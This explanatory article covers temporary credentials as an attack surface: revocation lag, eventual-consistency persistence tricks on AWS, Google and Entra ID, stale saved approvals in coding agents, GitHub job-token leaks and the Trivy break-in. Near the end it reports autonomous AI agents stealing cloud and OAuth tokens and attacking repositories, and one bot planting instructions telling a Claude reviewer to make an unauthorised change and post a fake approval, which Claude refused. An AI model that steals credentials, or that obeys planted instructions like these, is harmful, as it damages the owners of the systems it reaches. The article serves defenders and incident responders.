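# Temporary access granted by automated systems as an attack surface

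## What a temporary grant is and how it ends

Temporary access is permission that a computer system grants for a limited time, usually minutes or hours, in place of a password or key that works indefinitely. Cloud platforms issue it to programs that need to reach a database. File-storage services put it into links, and the build systems that turn source code into finished software issue it for a single job. AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions through tools, also receive it, and some record what their users have approved. Here, "automated system" means any other software that acts without a person at the keyboard.

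The time limit exists mainly because credentials leak. People paste them into chats, programs write them to log files, and malware copies them off laptops. A stolen credential that stops working within the hour is much less useful to a thief than one that works for years. This is the argument for replacing standing privilege (access that exists even when no one is using it) with just-in-time access, which a system grants on request for a limited time.

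A temporary grant's actual lifetime often differs from its advertised one. Between 2023 and 2026, attackers used temporary access before it expired, and researchers found access that still worked after its owners believed they had cancelled it. How much time an attacker gets depends on how the grant ends, which varies between systems more than their similar expiry times suggest.

### From request to expiry

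A grant is a decision that lets a person, program or agent perform certain actions on certain resources. For example, a shop's reporting program copies the morning's sales into a cloud folder every day at noon. The program asks the cloud platform for access and proves which account it runs under. An issuing server checks that the account is active and that the shop's rules let it write to the folder, then sends back a token, which is a string of characters that expires at 13:00. The program attaches the token to each request it makes to the storage service. The copying is done by 12:04, but the token keeps working until 13:00 unless someone revokes it, which means ordering the grant to end early.

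The 56 minutes between the end of the job and the end of the token are residual authority, permission that still works after the task that justified it has ended. Some authors call it lingering authority. It arises here because the platform gives tokens a fixed lifetime and receives no signal when the copying finishes.

Many such strings are bearer tokens, which give access to whoever holds them without an identity check, so a thief only has to copy one. The owner's copy still works, and nothing looks wrong.

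Cloud platforms let customers choose how long temporary credentials last, within limits. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, they last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. Much of this access goes through roles, which are named sets of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. An AWS role's credentials last one hour by default, and customers can set a maximum of 12 hours. At Google Cloud, credentials for service accounts, which belong to programs, last up to 60 minutes by default and up to 12 hours if the customer extends the limit.

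OAuth, the standard behind many "connect this app to your account" buttons, uses two tokens. A short-lived access token opens the service, and a longer-lived refresh token is used to get new access tokens. In Microsoft's version, the access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes and the refresh token 14 days or more, so a calendar app connected to a mailbox has to request a new access token about once an hour. The user doesn't see these requests. The issuer can refuse any of them, for instance because the user has left the company.

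A refresh token is more useful to a thief than an access token. It carries all the permissions the user gave the app, and an attacker can use it to keep getting new access tokens. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, warns of this and recommends rotation as one defence. Under rotation, each use of a refresh token returns a new one and cancels the old one. If a thief and the real app both hold the same token, the second to use it presents a cancelled token. The server cannot tell which of them is the thief, so it cancels the current token as well, and the real app has to ask the user for permission again. Rotation exposes the theft only if both try to use the token, so if the user has stopped opening the app, the thief can keep refreshing undetected.

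A link can also carry a token inside its address. This is convenient because anyone who has the address can open the file without an account. Password-reset emails work the same way, with a link that briefly stands in for the password. When someone forwards a link or a browser saves it in its history, the token is copied with it.

With stored approvals in AI agents, there may be no string to steal. A coding agent typically asks its user before it runs a command. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", and for a shell command the program then normally saves a rule to a settings file. The rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. To exploit a saved rule, an attacker has to get the agent itself to do something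 the rule already covers. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such approvals residual authority, because they stay usable beyond the conditions that justified them.

### Looked-up tokens and signed tokens

Whether anyone can end a grant early depends largely on how the service checks it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes list-oriented systems, in which each protected object has a list of who may use it, from ticket-oriented systems, in which each user holds unforgeable tickets. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes a closely related choice for access tokens.

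A looked-up token is a reference number that means nothing by itself. Each time a program presents one, the service checks with the issuer what the token allows. The issuer revokes a token by changing its own record, which makes the next lookup fail.

A signed token contains the account, the permissions, the expiry time and a digital signature that only the issuer can produce and that anyone with the issuer's public key can verify. The service checks the signature and expiry time and decides whether to allow access without contacting the issuer, so a change in the issuer's records has no effect on the decision.

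Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) shows what this means in Entra ID, the system that handles sign-ins to Microsoft's cloud services. An administrator who suspects a break-in can disable the user's account and revoke its refresh tokens. This stops the attacker from obtaining new access tokens, but an access token the attacker already has keeps working until it expires, up to 90 minutes later. OAuth defines a standard address where apps can send revocation requests, but Entra ID does not offer one. Adding it would not help much with signed tokens, because the request goes to the issuer, which does not notify the services holding the data.

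Designers accept this because lookups would add a round trip to the issuer for every request to every service, which Microsoft considers too much overhead at its scale. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention a compromise that pairs short-lived access tokens with refresh tokens, which limits how long a revoked grant can survive. But when Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes, it found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks".

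Microsoft's current answer is to have the issuer notify the services. Under continuous access evaluation, Entra ID sends participating services a message when, for example, an administrator disables an account or a user changes a password, and those services then refuse tokens that are still formally valid. The idea is sound, but few services appear to support it. Insinuator obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft resources and found support in 33 of them. Azure Key Vault, which stores other systems' passwords and keys, showed no sign of supporting it. A participating service also cannot require the protection, because the app chooses with each request whether to ask for a token that supports it. A thief with a stolen refresh token that is not tied to a device can therefore request a token without the protection.

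Because revocation is supposed to be quick, Microsoft lets the new tokens last up to 28 hours, although only 7 of the 33 resources in Insinuator's sample issued tokens that long-lived. An administrator can bring the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

Publishing a list of cancelled tokens is another way to tell services that check signatures locally about cancellations. One such proposal for OAuth expired without adoption. *Token Status List (TSL)*, a newer design by Looker, Bastian and Bormann, was awaiting publication as a standard in November 2026. Any list still leaves a delay, since a service that fetches it every ten minutes can be ten minutes out of date.

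AWS does something in between. Its temporary credentials stay valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked", according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, but AWS checks the permissions behind them on every request. An administrator can therefore make a stolen credential useless by removing those permissions, though the change may take a few minutes to have an effect. Elsewhere, AWS describes this change in permissions as revoking the credentials.

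Google Cloud handles service accounts similarly. Nobody can cancel a stolen token, so the responder disables the whole account or adds a rule that denies the account access. Disabling the account also cuts off every legitimate program that runs under it. Google Cloud tells responders to wait at least 60 minutes before switching the account back on, or longer if they have extended token lifetimes, because the stolen token has to expire first.

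### How long a thief has

Revocation is rarely instantaneous, even with lookups. A large service runs on many servers, and Lodderstedt and colleagues allow for a period in which some servers have received a cancellation and others have not. Revocation lag is the time between the order to end a grant and the moment every server refuses it.

The usable window is the time from when an attacker obtains a grant until the service refuses it:

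usable window = the earlier of (expiry) and (revocation time + revocation lag), minus the time of theft

If the result is negative, the window is zero, because the thief has stolen something already dead.

Suppose someone steals the shop's noon token from a log file at 12:05, and an administrator notices the theft and revokes the token at 12:20. The table gives the result for a lag of 23 minutes and for two variations.

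| Token | Service refuses it from | Usable window |
|---|---|---|
| Expires 13:00, revoked at 12:20, lag of 23 minutes | 12:43 | 38 minutes |
| Expires 13:00, revocation impossible | 13:00 | 55 minutes |
| Expires 12:15 | 12:15 | 10 minutes |

The administrator in the first row reacted within 15 minutes but saved only 17 minutes compared with doing nothing. Because revocation took 23 minutes to take effect, an order given after 12:37 would have saved no time, as the token would have expired first. In the third row, the token expires five minutes before anyone tries to revoke it. The main advantage of a short lifetime over revocation is that it works even if nobody notices the theft.

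The same arithmetic shows how much the safety of Microsoft's 28-hour tokens depends on detecting theft. If the token is revoked at 12:20 and the revocation takes five minutes to take effect, roughly the slow end of what Insinuator measured in a small test, the thief has access for 20 minutes. If nobody notices the theft and nothing else triggers a revocation, the thief has access for 27 hours and 55 minutes.

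The program had finished its work at 12:04, a minute before the theft, so every minute in the table is residual authority. If the token had stopped working when the job ended, the thief could not have used it.

The formula covers only one credential, but a thief may be able to get another. If the stolen token allows its holder to create keys, the thief can immediately create a permanent one and keep using it after the service refuses the token at 12:43, as calculated. Cutting the token's life to 15 minutes would not prevent this, because the token would still work at 12:05 and the thief needs it only for a moment. Google Cloud therefore tells responders to search the logs for service-account keys, user accounts and login keys that appeared during the incident.

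Revoking sessions can leave a similar gap at AWS. Revocation blocks everyone already using a role but not anyone who assumes it afterwards, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. A thief who has only the session credentials loses access, but one who can also assume the role can start a new session unless the administrator prevents that too.

A token's permissions therefore matter as well as its lifetime. The shop's program needed to write to only one folder, and a token limited to that folder could not have created a key, even while it was valid.

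### When the answer goes stale

A driver checks the mirror, sees an empty lane, turns to answer a child in the back seat, and then changes lanes. The lane was empty when the driver looked, but another car may have entered it since.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program then acts on the outdated result. Signed tokens inherently have this flaw. The issuer checks at 12:00 that the account is active, an administrator disables it at 12:20, and at 12:30 the storage service still relies on the noon check. Expiry limits how old the check can be, and a lookup on each request repeats it.

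Zhang and colleagues see the same structure in stored approvals, where the effect of the approved action is usually what changes. Suppose a user lets Claude Code run `npm test`, a command that starts whatever test script the project defines, and tells it not to ask again. A week later, another contributor rewrites the script. The agent runs `npm test` again under the saved rule, but the command now starts a different program. A saved rule normally stays until someone removes it, so there is no expiry time to limit the damage.

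*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide on permission at each tool call instead of relying on one broad credential issued at the start. That would deal with the disabled account. It would do less for the rewritten script if the check only compares the text of the command with the saved rule, as Claude Code's rules do, because the text still matches. The check would have to look at the script itself to catch the change.

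## Deleted cloud keys that keep working: AWS and Google

When an administrator deletes a key on AWS or Google Cloud, it disappears from the screen at once, but some of the servers that check keys still accept it. This lasts about four seconds on AWS and up to 23 minutes for one common type of Google key. The shop example uses the 23-minute worst case.

Both companies use eventual consistency, which means that one server records a change immediately and the others receive it later. Until the change reaches all of them, one server can accept a key that another rejects.

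### Why a deletion arrives late

AWS keeps its customers' accounts, keys and permissions in its Identity and Access Management (IAM) service. According to AWS's 2023 post *How to monitor and query IAM resources at scale*, IAM has two parts. Administrators read and edit the records in the control plane, which shows each change immediately. The data plane decides whether to allow each request that a program sends to an AWS service, and a change can take "several seconds or longer" to reach it.

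AWS chose this design because of the volume of requests. Its permission check handled a couple of thousand requests a second in 2011, and by 2023 its identity systems handled more than half a billion calls a second. Checking every call against one central record would be slow, and a fault in that record could stop every service that depends on it. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* attributes the delay partly to the time it takes to copy data between servers and regions. The rest comes from caching, in which a server keeps a recent answer and reuses it until a timer runs out.

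The delay can grow when something breaks. In December 2023, AWS investigated "increased propagation delays" for new and recently changed users, credentials and permissions, according to a copy of its status messages in IsDown's *Outage in AWS* (2023). Existing credentials worked normally throughout. A stolen key was an existing credential and its deletion was a recent change, so a company that deleted one that day may have waited longer than usual for it to stop working.

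At Google, the delay depends on how the administrator removes the access. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* gives about two minutes, possibly longer, for a policy change and several minutes to several hours for a change to group membership. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to take effect than adding someone. Removing an intruder's account from a group is therefore the slowest of these methods for cutting off access.

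### How an intruder can use four seconds

In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Eduard Agavriloae, who leads research at the cloud security company OFFENSAI, put the delay on AWS at about four seconds. That gives an intruder little time to search for data, but one who can edit permissions can make better use of it.

Suppose a responder finds that someone has stolen an administrator's credentials, and attaches a policy to the administrator's account that denies every action. The control plane shows the policy immediately, but the data plane doesn't enforce it for four seconds, so the stolen credentials can still edit policies. The intruder's script, which checks the account every second, deletes the policy before it takes effect. The responder may believe that the account is locked while the intruder still has full access.

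Revocation lag normally gives a thief four more seconds of access. In this attack, the intruder can use the lag to cancel the revocation, but only if they can see the change before it takes effect and the stolen credentials include the right to change permissions. A token limited to one folder, like the one the shop's program needed, would not be enough.

kabinet's *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, an independent write-up from 2026, repeated the AWS experiment with the same result. The test script deleted the blocking policy three seconds after it appeared, and the credentials still worked nine seconds after that. kabinet then tried other clouds, with only a run or two on most of them. At Google, a service account with full rights over a project was able to switch itself back on after an administrator disabled it, within a window of about five seconds.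 On Alibaba Cloud, a user could still list policies for about six seconds after a policy denied everything.

In one run, Microsoft's Entra ID took 9 seconds to cut off a disabled account. In another, a script running under the account detected the change after 14 seconds and re-enabled the account. The token kept working for about ten more seconds, until continuous access evaluation cancelled it. Signing in again did not restore access at first, but access came back later. Microsoft's mechanism interrupted the intruder but left the account enabled, so a responder would still have to notice this and disable it again.

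AWS has closed one of the routes that Agavriloae reported, so a deleted access key can no longer create a new access key during the delay. Agavriloae found that the other routes still worked.

### What still works against such an intruder

OFFENSAI has released a tool called notyet that automates this kind of resistance so companies can test their emergency procedures. Sonrai Security's *Fighting Eventual Consistency-Based Persistence* describes an attempt to remove it from an AWS account where it held administrator rights. The tester tried nearly a dozen methods, including those in AWS's guidance for responders, and most failed.

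When the tester deleted or edited the policy that gave the tool its rights, the tool restored it. The tool also reversed the change when the tester added a denying policy, capped the account's permissions or moved the user into a restricted group. AWS's "revoke sessions" button attaches a denying policy, so the tool removed that too. AWS's automated containment scripts take the same steps as a human responder and failed for the same reason.

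Deactivating the access key did not stop the tool, despite AWS's fix. A deactivated key cannot create another key, but it can still do other things for a few seconds. The tool used that time to create a separate identity with administrator rights. It could then do everything else from the new identity, without the few-second limit.

The reliable defence was a service control policy, a rule that a company sets for all its AWS accounts from one management account. An intruder may well see the policy coming but cannot delete it, because even an administrator inside an ordinary account lacks permission to do so. Agavriloae recommends applying the policy before deleting keys and revoking sessions. It is available only to customers who group their accounts under AWS Organizations, and it does not restrict the management account itself, so a small company with a single account cannot use this defence.

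Sonrai Security's tester also had some success with a script that repeatedly disabled new keys. The script sometimes acted between two of the tool's steps, and it only had to succeed once, but a quicker tool could evade it. Sonrai Security's own product also worked, mainly because it applies service control policies. The company has an interest in that result, and its tester had helped to harden the tool before its release, but the explanation for what worked doesn't depend on either fact.

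### Sixteen minutes at Google

A Google API key is a string that a program sends with its requests to services such as Maps or Gemini, Google's AI model. It has no built-in expiry, so the normal way to stop people from using a leaked key is to delete it. Joe Leon measured how long a deleted key keeps working, and the security company Aikido published the results in May 2026 as *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*.

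In each trial, Leon's team created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second with it until several minutes had passed without a success. They ran ten trials over two days and made spot checks a few weeks later to rule out a passing network fault. The deleted keys kept working for a median of about 16 minutes, with a shortest time of nearly 8 minutes and a longest of nearly 23. Keys for Maps and for BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, behaved like keys for Gemini.

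Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. This happens because the systems are eventually consistent, so a request can still succeed if it reaches a server that has not yet received the deletion. A thief whose request is refused can try again and may reach such a server.

At the test's rate of 3 to 5 requests a second, 16 minutes is enough time for 2,880 to 4,800 requests, only some of which would succeed. A second experiment by Leon's team gives a rough idea of how many. Over five trials, the team sent requests at the same time from machines in the eastern United States, western Europe and Southeast Asia. The median success rate across the whole window was about 49% from both the United States and Europe, and 22% from Asia. At those rates, roughly 1,400 to 2,350 requests would succeed in 16 minutes from the United States or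 Europe, and 630 to 1,060 from Asia.

These numbers are probably low for a real attack, because the team limited its request rate to avoid straining Google's systems and a thief would not. Leon could not say whether faster requests would also have lengthened the window by reaching a slow server that the test missed. If the key's project has Gemini enabled, a thief may need only a handful of successful requests to copy files that the owner uploaded or conversations that the service had cached. Other thieves may want to use the model at the owner's expense. Bitdefender, another security company, notes that the spending caps for Google's higher-tier customers range from $20,000 to $100,000 or more.

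The owner can't do much in the meantime. Google offers no way to speed up the deletion or confirm it has finished. Its usage graph is worth watching because it shows requests that succeed with the deleted key, but it groups refused requests with those from every other deleted key in the project. Leon advises treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation.

The delay also undermines just-in-time access. If a company issued an API key for a five-minute job and deleted it at the end, it would have to assume that the key might work for another 23 minutes, more than four times as long as the job itself.

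### Google's reason for leaving it

Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". Leon understood the company's position to be that the delay is a known property of the system and not a security issue. Bitdefender gives a slightly different account, in which Google classed the behaviour as intended and a fix as infeasible.

Aikido's measurements make it hard to accept the general claim that fast revocation is infeasible. Deleting a service account key, which a program uses to prove which account it runs under, took effect in about 5 seconds, and deleting one of the newer Gemini keys took about a minute. Google runs both systems at its usual scale. The table compares these delays with the others.

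| What the responder does | Time until access stops | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Changes permissions on AWS | about 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Deletes a Google service account key | about 5 seconds | Leon |
| Disables a Google service account | about 5 seconds | kabinet |
| Denies all actions on Alibaba Cloud | about 7 seconds | kabinet |
| Disables an Entra ID account | 9 to 25 seconds | kabinet |
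| Deletes a newer Gemini key | about 1 minute | Leon |
| Changes a Google access policy | about 2 minutes or longer | Google Cloud |
| Deletes an older Google API key | 8 to 23 minutes, median 16 | Leon |
| Changes a Google group's membership | minutes to hours | Google Cloud |

The faster types show that Google can revoke a credential quickly, but speeding up revocation of the older keys might still be expensive, because they may run on different systems that Leon could only observe from outside. Google may have meant that rebuilding those systems was not worth the cost, which would be a more believable reason.

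The other half of the defence, that the delay is known, is weaker. Google documents eventual consistency for IAM in general, but Leon found no such warning for API keys, and the two minutes Google gives for a policy change is an eighth of the median delay Leon measured. Google also told users on the deletion screen that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests", a sentence it could have corrected without making revocation faster.

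### Sessions that outlive their keys

Even if the deletion of a stolen key takes effect in seconds, the thief may still have working credentials made from it. AWS and Google both let a program exchange a long-lived key for a temporary credential, which is meant to be safer but does not necessarily stop working when the key does.

On AWS, someone who steals a user's access key can use it to request a federation session, a set of temporary credentials originally meant for giving someone else limited access. Frichette explains in *Survive Access Key Deletion with sts:GetFederationToken* that the session keeps working after the owner deletes the key, and that the thief can request a lifetime of up to 36 hours. If the thief creates a session at 12:19 on Monday and the owner deletes the key at 12:20, the session can last until 00:19 on Wednesday. Attackers have used this technique in real intrusions.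 Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* also reports intruders who generated temporary credentials from long-lived keys, in that case to sign in to AWS's web console.

A federation session cannot do more than the user behind it, and it cannot change permissions through AWS's programming interface. The second restriction no longer applies if the thief uses the session to open the web console, although doing so leaves traces that defenders can look for. Frichette recommends denying all actions to the user as well as deleting the key, because AWS checks the user's permissions on each request. If the intruder can also edit those permissions, the denial needs to come from a service control policy.

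Google's service account tokens can also outlast a deleted key. Google Cloud warns that these tokens exist separately from the key or permission that generated them, so Leon's five seconds applies only to the key. A thief who used the key to get a token just before the deletion can use that token until it expires, typically within an hour, unless the responder also disables the account or denies it access. In kabinet's test, disabling the account took about five seconds to work.

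Tokens that belong to a person are easier to revoke. Google lets a responder revoke a user's refresh token, which also cancels the access tokens that came from it.

### How quickly thieves try a key

How much these lags matter depends on how soon a thief uses the key. Researchers measure this by leaving decoy AWS credentials where thieves look for them. The decoys work but give little or no real access, and they send an alert when someone tries them.

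The best-known range for how quickly thieves use stolen AWS keys, 30 to 105 seconds, comes from CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (security blog, 20 May 2026; full copy at longform.social). CyberDesserts put decoy keys on a server that looked like part of an AI company's systems and watched for five days. In six cases, the time between reading a key and using it on AWS fell within that range, and in four it was under 90 seconds. In the first case, one machine read the file and another tried the key less than 50 seconds later, which suggests the whole process was automated. A seventh case took 37 minutes, perhaps because the thief's software processed stolen keys in batches.

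The sample is small, and the figures are less exact than they look. CyberDesserts gives the first case as 28 to 48 seconds, which could put it just below the stated minimum. Only two of the six decoy keys triggered an alert, so several thieves must have taken the same key, and matching each theft to a later use requires some inference. The server was also in a single region. These limitations do not make it likely that the true figure is hours.

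*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports even faster use in a later measurement, in which a group of decoy servers gave out temporary AWS credentials. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds was using them to call the cheapest of Amazon's own AI models on Bedrock, AWS's service for running such models. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels did the same, again after ten seconds. AWS refused every call because the decoys had no permission to use the model.

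The credentials in that second study were already temporary, but that made no difference to the first attempt. The shortest lifetime AWS allows is 15 minutes, which is more than enough for a thief who needs ten seconds. A short lifetime helps more against later attempts. CyberDesserts saw machines try one of its keys again at least 17 hours after the server had gone offline, and a 15-minute credential would have expired by then.

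An intruder can do serious damage in a few minutes. Sysdig, a cloud security company, investigated one who found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and went on to take over 19 identities in the victim's account. The intruder was running code in the account through AWS's Lambda service eight minutes after stealing the credentials, according to Sysdig findings quoted in Security Boulevard's *Attackers Used AI to Breach an AWS Environment in 8 Minutes* (2026). The shortest time that a deleted Google API key kept working in Leon's trials was also about eight minutes, although a Google API key would rarely give a thief that much power.

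On AWS, noticing the theft usually takes far longer than revoking the key. According to CyberDesserts, AWS typically delivers its activity logs 5 to 15 minutes after an event, so a four-second delay in revocation hardly matters unless the intruder can undo it. With an older Google API key, revocation is the slower step. Even if the owner deletes the key at the moment of the theft, it stays usable for a median of 16 minutes. In the worst case it stays usable for 23 minutes, so the owner would have had to delete it within 14 minutes of the theft to shut out even the slow thief who waited 37 minutes.

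Decoys shorten the first delay. A thief can't easily tell a decoy from a real key, and hrbrmstr points out that a ten-second test means an alert within about ten seconds. The server's owner can then cancel the real credentials stored next to the decoy without waiting for the logs.

*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes a common standard under which every leaked credential is "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". This would greatly improve on procedures that wait for a person to read a ticket. But the minute starts when defenders find the leak, which may be long after a thief did, and a key could count as "dying" while it keeps working for 16 minutes, if the provider's servers take that long to refuse it.

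### An AI agent looking for AWS credentials

In December 2026, the AI company Perplexity reported that an autonomous AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to steal cloud credentials from its systems. The aim was to run advanced AI models at someone else's expense through Bedrock, the first service tried by the thieves hrbrmstr described. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) dates the first accounts to 24–28 October and the first alarm to 2 November. Among other things, the agent tried to trick Perplexity's servers into fetching the temporary credentials that AWS gives to programs running on its machines.

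None of it worked, according to Perplexity, whose own account is the basis for the press reports, so the case gives no measurement of how fast an AI agent uses a stolen key. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent made about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its busiest, an average of about 62 a second. At that rate, a thief with a deleted Google API key could make about 59,000 attempts in 16 minutes, if Google did not slow the requests down.

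Perplexity's investigators found the attacker's server open to the internet, with files from attacks on two other companies. The agent had more success at one of them, where it found a customer's OAuth token in the history of a code repository and used it to take administrator control of that customer's workspace. Someone had deleted the token from the current version of the code, but it remained in older versions and still worked, because deleting a token from a file does not revoke it.

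## Build-system tokens: GitHub job tokens and the Trivy compromise

A build service runs its jobs itself, so unlike the cloud platform in the shop example, it can detect when a job has finished. GitHub, a site where developers store code and turn it into finished software, cancels each job's token as soon as the job ends.

This removes most residual authority, but a thief can still use the token while the job is running, as researchers did in 2024. The attackers who broke into Trivy, a popular security scanner, in 2026 had more time because they stole a token that was not tied to a single job.

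### A token for each job

GitHub's build service is called GitHub Actions. A project's developers write a file called a workflow, which lists jobs and the events that start them. For example, every change to the code might start a job that compiles the program and tests it. Each job runs on a machine called a runner.

Before each job, GitHub issues a new token called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which the job can use to fetch the code or post its results. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and the project can restrict it further, such as to read-only access. It expires when the job finishes. If the job hangs, the token can last up to 6 hours on GitHub's own runners and 24 hours on a runner the project supplies.

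Some jobs don't fit within these limits, such as those that need to change a second repository or run for more than a day. For the longer jobs, GitHub suggests a personal access token, which acts for a user account and keeps working after the job ends. Projects often save these tokens as secrets, which GitHub stores encrypted and supplies to jobs. A job can therefore have both a token that is about to expire and one that will last for months.

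### Tokens inside published files

Jobs often save files, such as test reports or compiled programs, for people to inspect or for later jobs to use. GitHub calls these files artifacts and keeps them for up to 90 days. In a public project, anyone can download them. In August 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *ArtiPACKED* that many projects were publishing their own tokens inside artifacts.

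Most of the leaks began with checkout, GitHub's step for copying a project's code onto the runner. By default, checkout also saved `GITHUB_TOKEN` in a hidden folder inside the copy so later commands could use it. Projects then published the whole copy, including the hidden folder. Other projects used super-linter, a code-checking tool that could write the job's tokens to a log file, and published the log.

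Unit 42 found working tokens for outside cloud services and two kinds of GitHub token. At first, the leaked copies of `GITHUB_TOKEN` were useless because GitHub released artifacts only after the workflow had finished, when the token had already expired. The other kind, `ACTIONS_RUNTIME_TOKEN`, lets a job manage its artifacts and cached files. It lasted about six hours, which was often long enough to download the artifact containing it and use it. Unit 42's researcher used one to replace a project's artifact with a different file, which a later job or a developer might have run.

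GitHub then released version 4 of its artifact feature, which let people download files while the workflow was still running. Users had asked for this, but it also let an outsider get `GITHUB_TOKEN` before it expired.

The researcher's first attempts failed by about two seconds. Most jobs upload their artifacts as the last step, so the token expired before the researcher could download the file and extract the token. The attack succeeded against clair, a Red Hat project whose job kept running after the upload. The researcher used the token to create a branch, a separate line of changes to the code. Creating a branch was a harmless test, but it requires the same permission as changing the code.

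To get the token before faster jobs finished, the researcher ran the attack on GitHub's own runners, where downloads were quicker, and extracted only the file that contained the token. This version sent dozens of requests a second. With these methods, Unit 42 was able to compromise dozens of projects, including a Google library that 1.6 million public projects refer to directly and a tool included in Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system.

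In these attacks, attackers could use the token from when the artifact appeared until the job ended. Cutting the token's six-hour limit to one hour would not have protected a job that published its token and then ran for another ten seconds.

### What GitHub has fixed since

GitHub classified Unit 42's report as informational and left users responsible for what they upload. The projects Unit 42 contacted fixed their workflows, and super-linter stopped writing those values to its log.

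GitHub later made this mistake harder to make. On 2 September 2024, it began excluding hidden files from uploaded artifacts by default (GitHub, 2024). In November 2025, it released version 6 of checkout, which saves the token in a separate file in the runner's temporary folder instead of inside the copied code, according to GitHub's release notes. A project that publishes its whole code folder with these versions should no longer publish the token with it. The changes don't help a project that stays on old versions or prints a token in an ordinary log file.

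On 27 April 2026, GitHub began moving job tokens from short reference strings to a signed format it calls stateless, to issue tokens faster and make its service more reliable under load (GitHub, 2026). In May, it gave developers a temporary way to request either format while they tested their software.

GitHub's documentation still says that a job token expires when its job finishes, so GitHub may check both the signature and whether the job is still running. Neither announcement explains how this works. If GitHub checked only the signature, a thief could download an artifact after the job had ended and still find a working token inside.

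### The theft at Trivy

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their builds, so it is often on the same machine as their secrets.

Anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. Since a stranger may have written the code, GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` setting runs jobs on outside pull requests without access to the project's secrets. The `pull_request_target` setting gives jobs that access. One of Trivy's workflows used `pull_request_target` and also ran code from the pull request, so a stranger could submit code that read Trivy's secrets. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the company's scanner detected this flaw on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack.

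At 00:18 UTC on 27 February 2026, an account named MegaGame10418 opened a pull request on Trivy. The pull request added code to search the runner's memory for secrets, and the account closed it 17 seconds later. The web address that collected the results received its last message at 00:27. BoostSecurity believes this was probably when the attacker obtained a personal access token with broad rights over the project.

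An account called hackerbot-claw attacked the same workflow the next day. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, dates that run to 03:28 UTC on 28 February. At 03:47, the attacker used the stolen token to deface Trivy's front page with a message, describing the token as "Revoked" and telling Aqua "You're safe now". The attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious code editor extension.

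The attacker used the token within 19 minutes of stealing it if the theft happened during Sharma's run, or more than 27 hours later if BoostSecurity is right. A Trivy maintainer thought that both accounts probably belonged to the same attacker, which makes the earlier date plausible. A job token stolen on the 27th would have expired long before the defacement, since it could last six hours at most, but the personal access token still worked.

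The hackerbot-claw account called itself an "autonomous security research agent" and said it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Sharma counts at least seven targets over about a week, but says in one place that the bot managed to run its code on four of them and in another that it did so on six. The bot adapted its method to each target, hiding commands in a branch name in one project and in file names in another.

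One target used Claude Code to review proposed changes. The bot replaced the project's instructions for Claude with a request to make an unauthorised change and post a fake approval. Claude recognised the trick and refused twice. The workflow also restricted the commands Claude could run, which would have limited the damage if Claude had been fooled.

### Why replacing the secrets may not have worked

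On 1 March, Aqua disclosed the break-in and began rotating its credentials. The attackers returned on 19 March. Aqua explained in the GitHub security advisory *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) that it had not revoked all the old credentials at once. The rotation took a few days, during which the attackers "could have" used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

Suppose a small project stores three secrets on GitHub: a bot's token that can edit the repository, a password for publishing releases and a key to cloud storage. A thief copies all three on Friday. Starting on Monday, the maintainer replaces one secret a day and cancels the old one. Every evening, the thief uses the bot's old token, if it still works, to add a workflow that sends out the current secrets.

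| Day | Secret replaced | What still works for the thief that night |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | None | Old bot token, old publishing password, old cloud key |
| Monday | Publishing password | Old bot token, **new publishing password**, old cloud key |
| Tuesday | Cloud key | Old bot token, **new publishing password**, **new cloud key** |
| Wednesday | Bot token | **New publishing password**, **new cloud key** |

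By Wednesday night, the maintainer has replaced every secret, and none of the credentials stolen on Friday works. The thief can still publish releases and open the cloud storage, even though the maintainer's checklist would show a completed rotation.

Replacing the bot's token first would have prevented this, because neither of the other two secrets can read the store. The maintainer would also have to cancel the old token before saving the new one. Otherwise the thief could use the old token to read the new one, and revocation lag could give the thief a little longer to do so.

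A project may have dozens of credentials, and its maintainers may not know which ones give access to others. It is safer to revoke them all and issue replacements only once the old ones have stopped working. Builds and releases stop in the meantime, so maintainers may be tempted to rotate the credentials gradually instead.

The thief in the example doesn't need anyone to approve the new workflow. *Two HashiCorp Bots Pushed Secret-Stealing Code to 12 Repositories* (Singh, 2026) describes a December 2026 case in which an attacker used two bot accounts at HashiCorp, a software company, to push secret-stealing workflows without merging anything into the main code.

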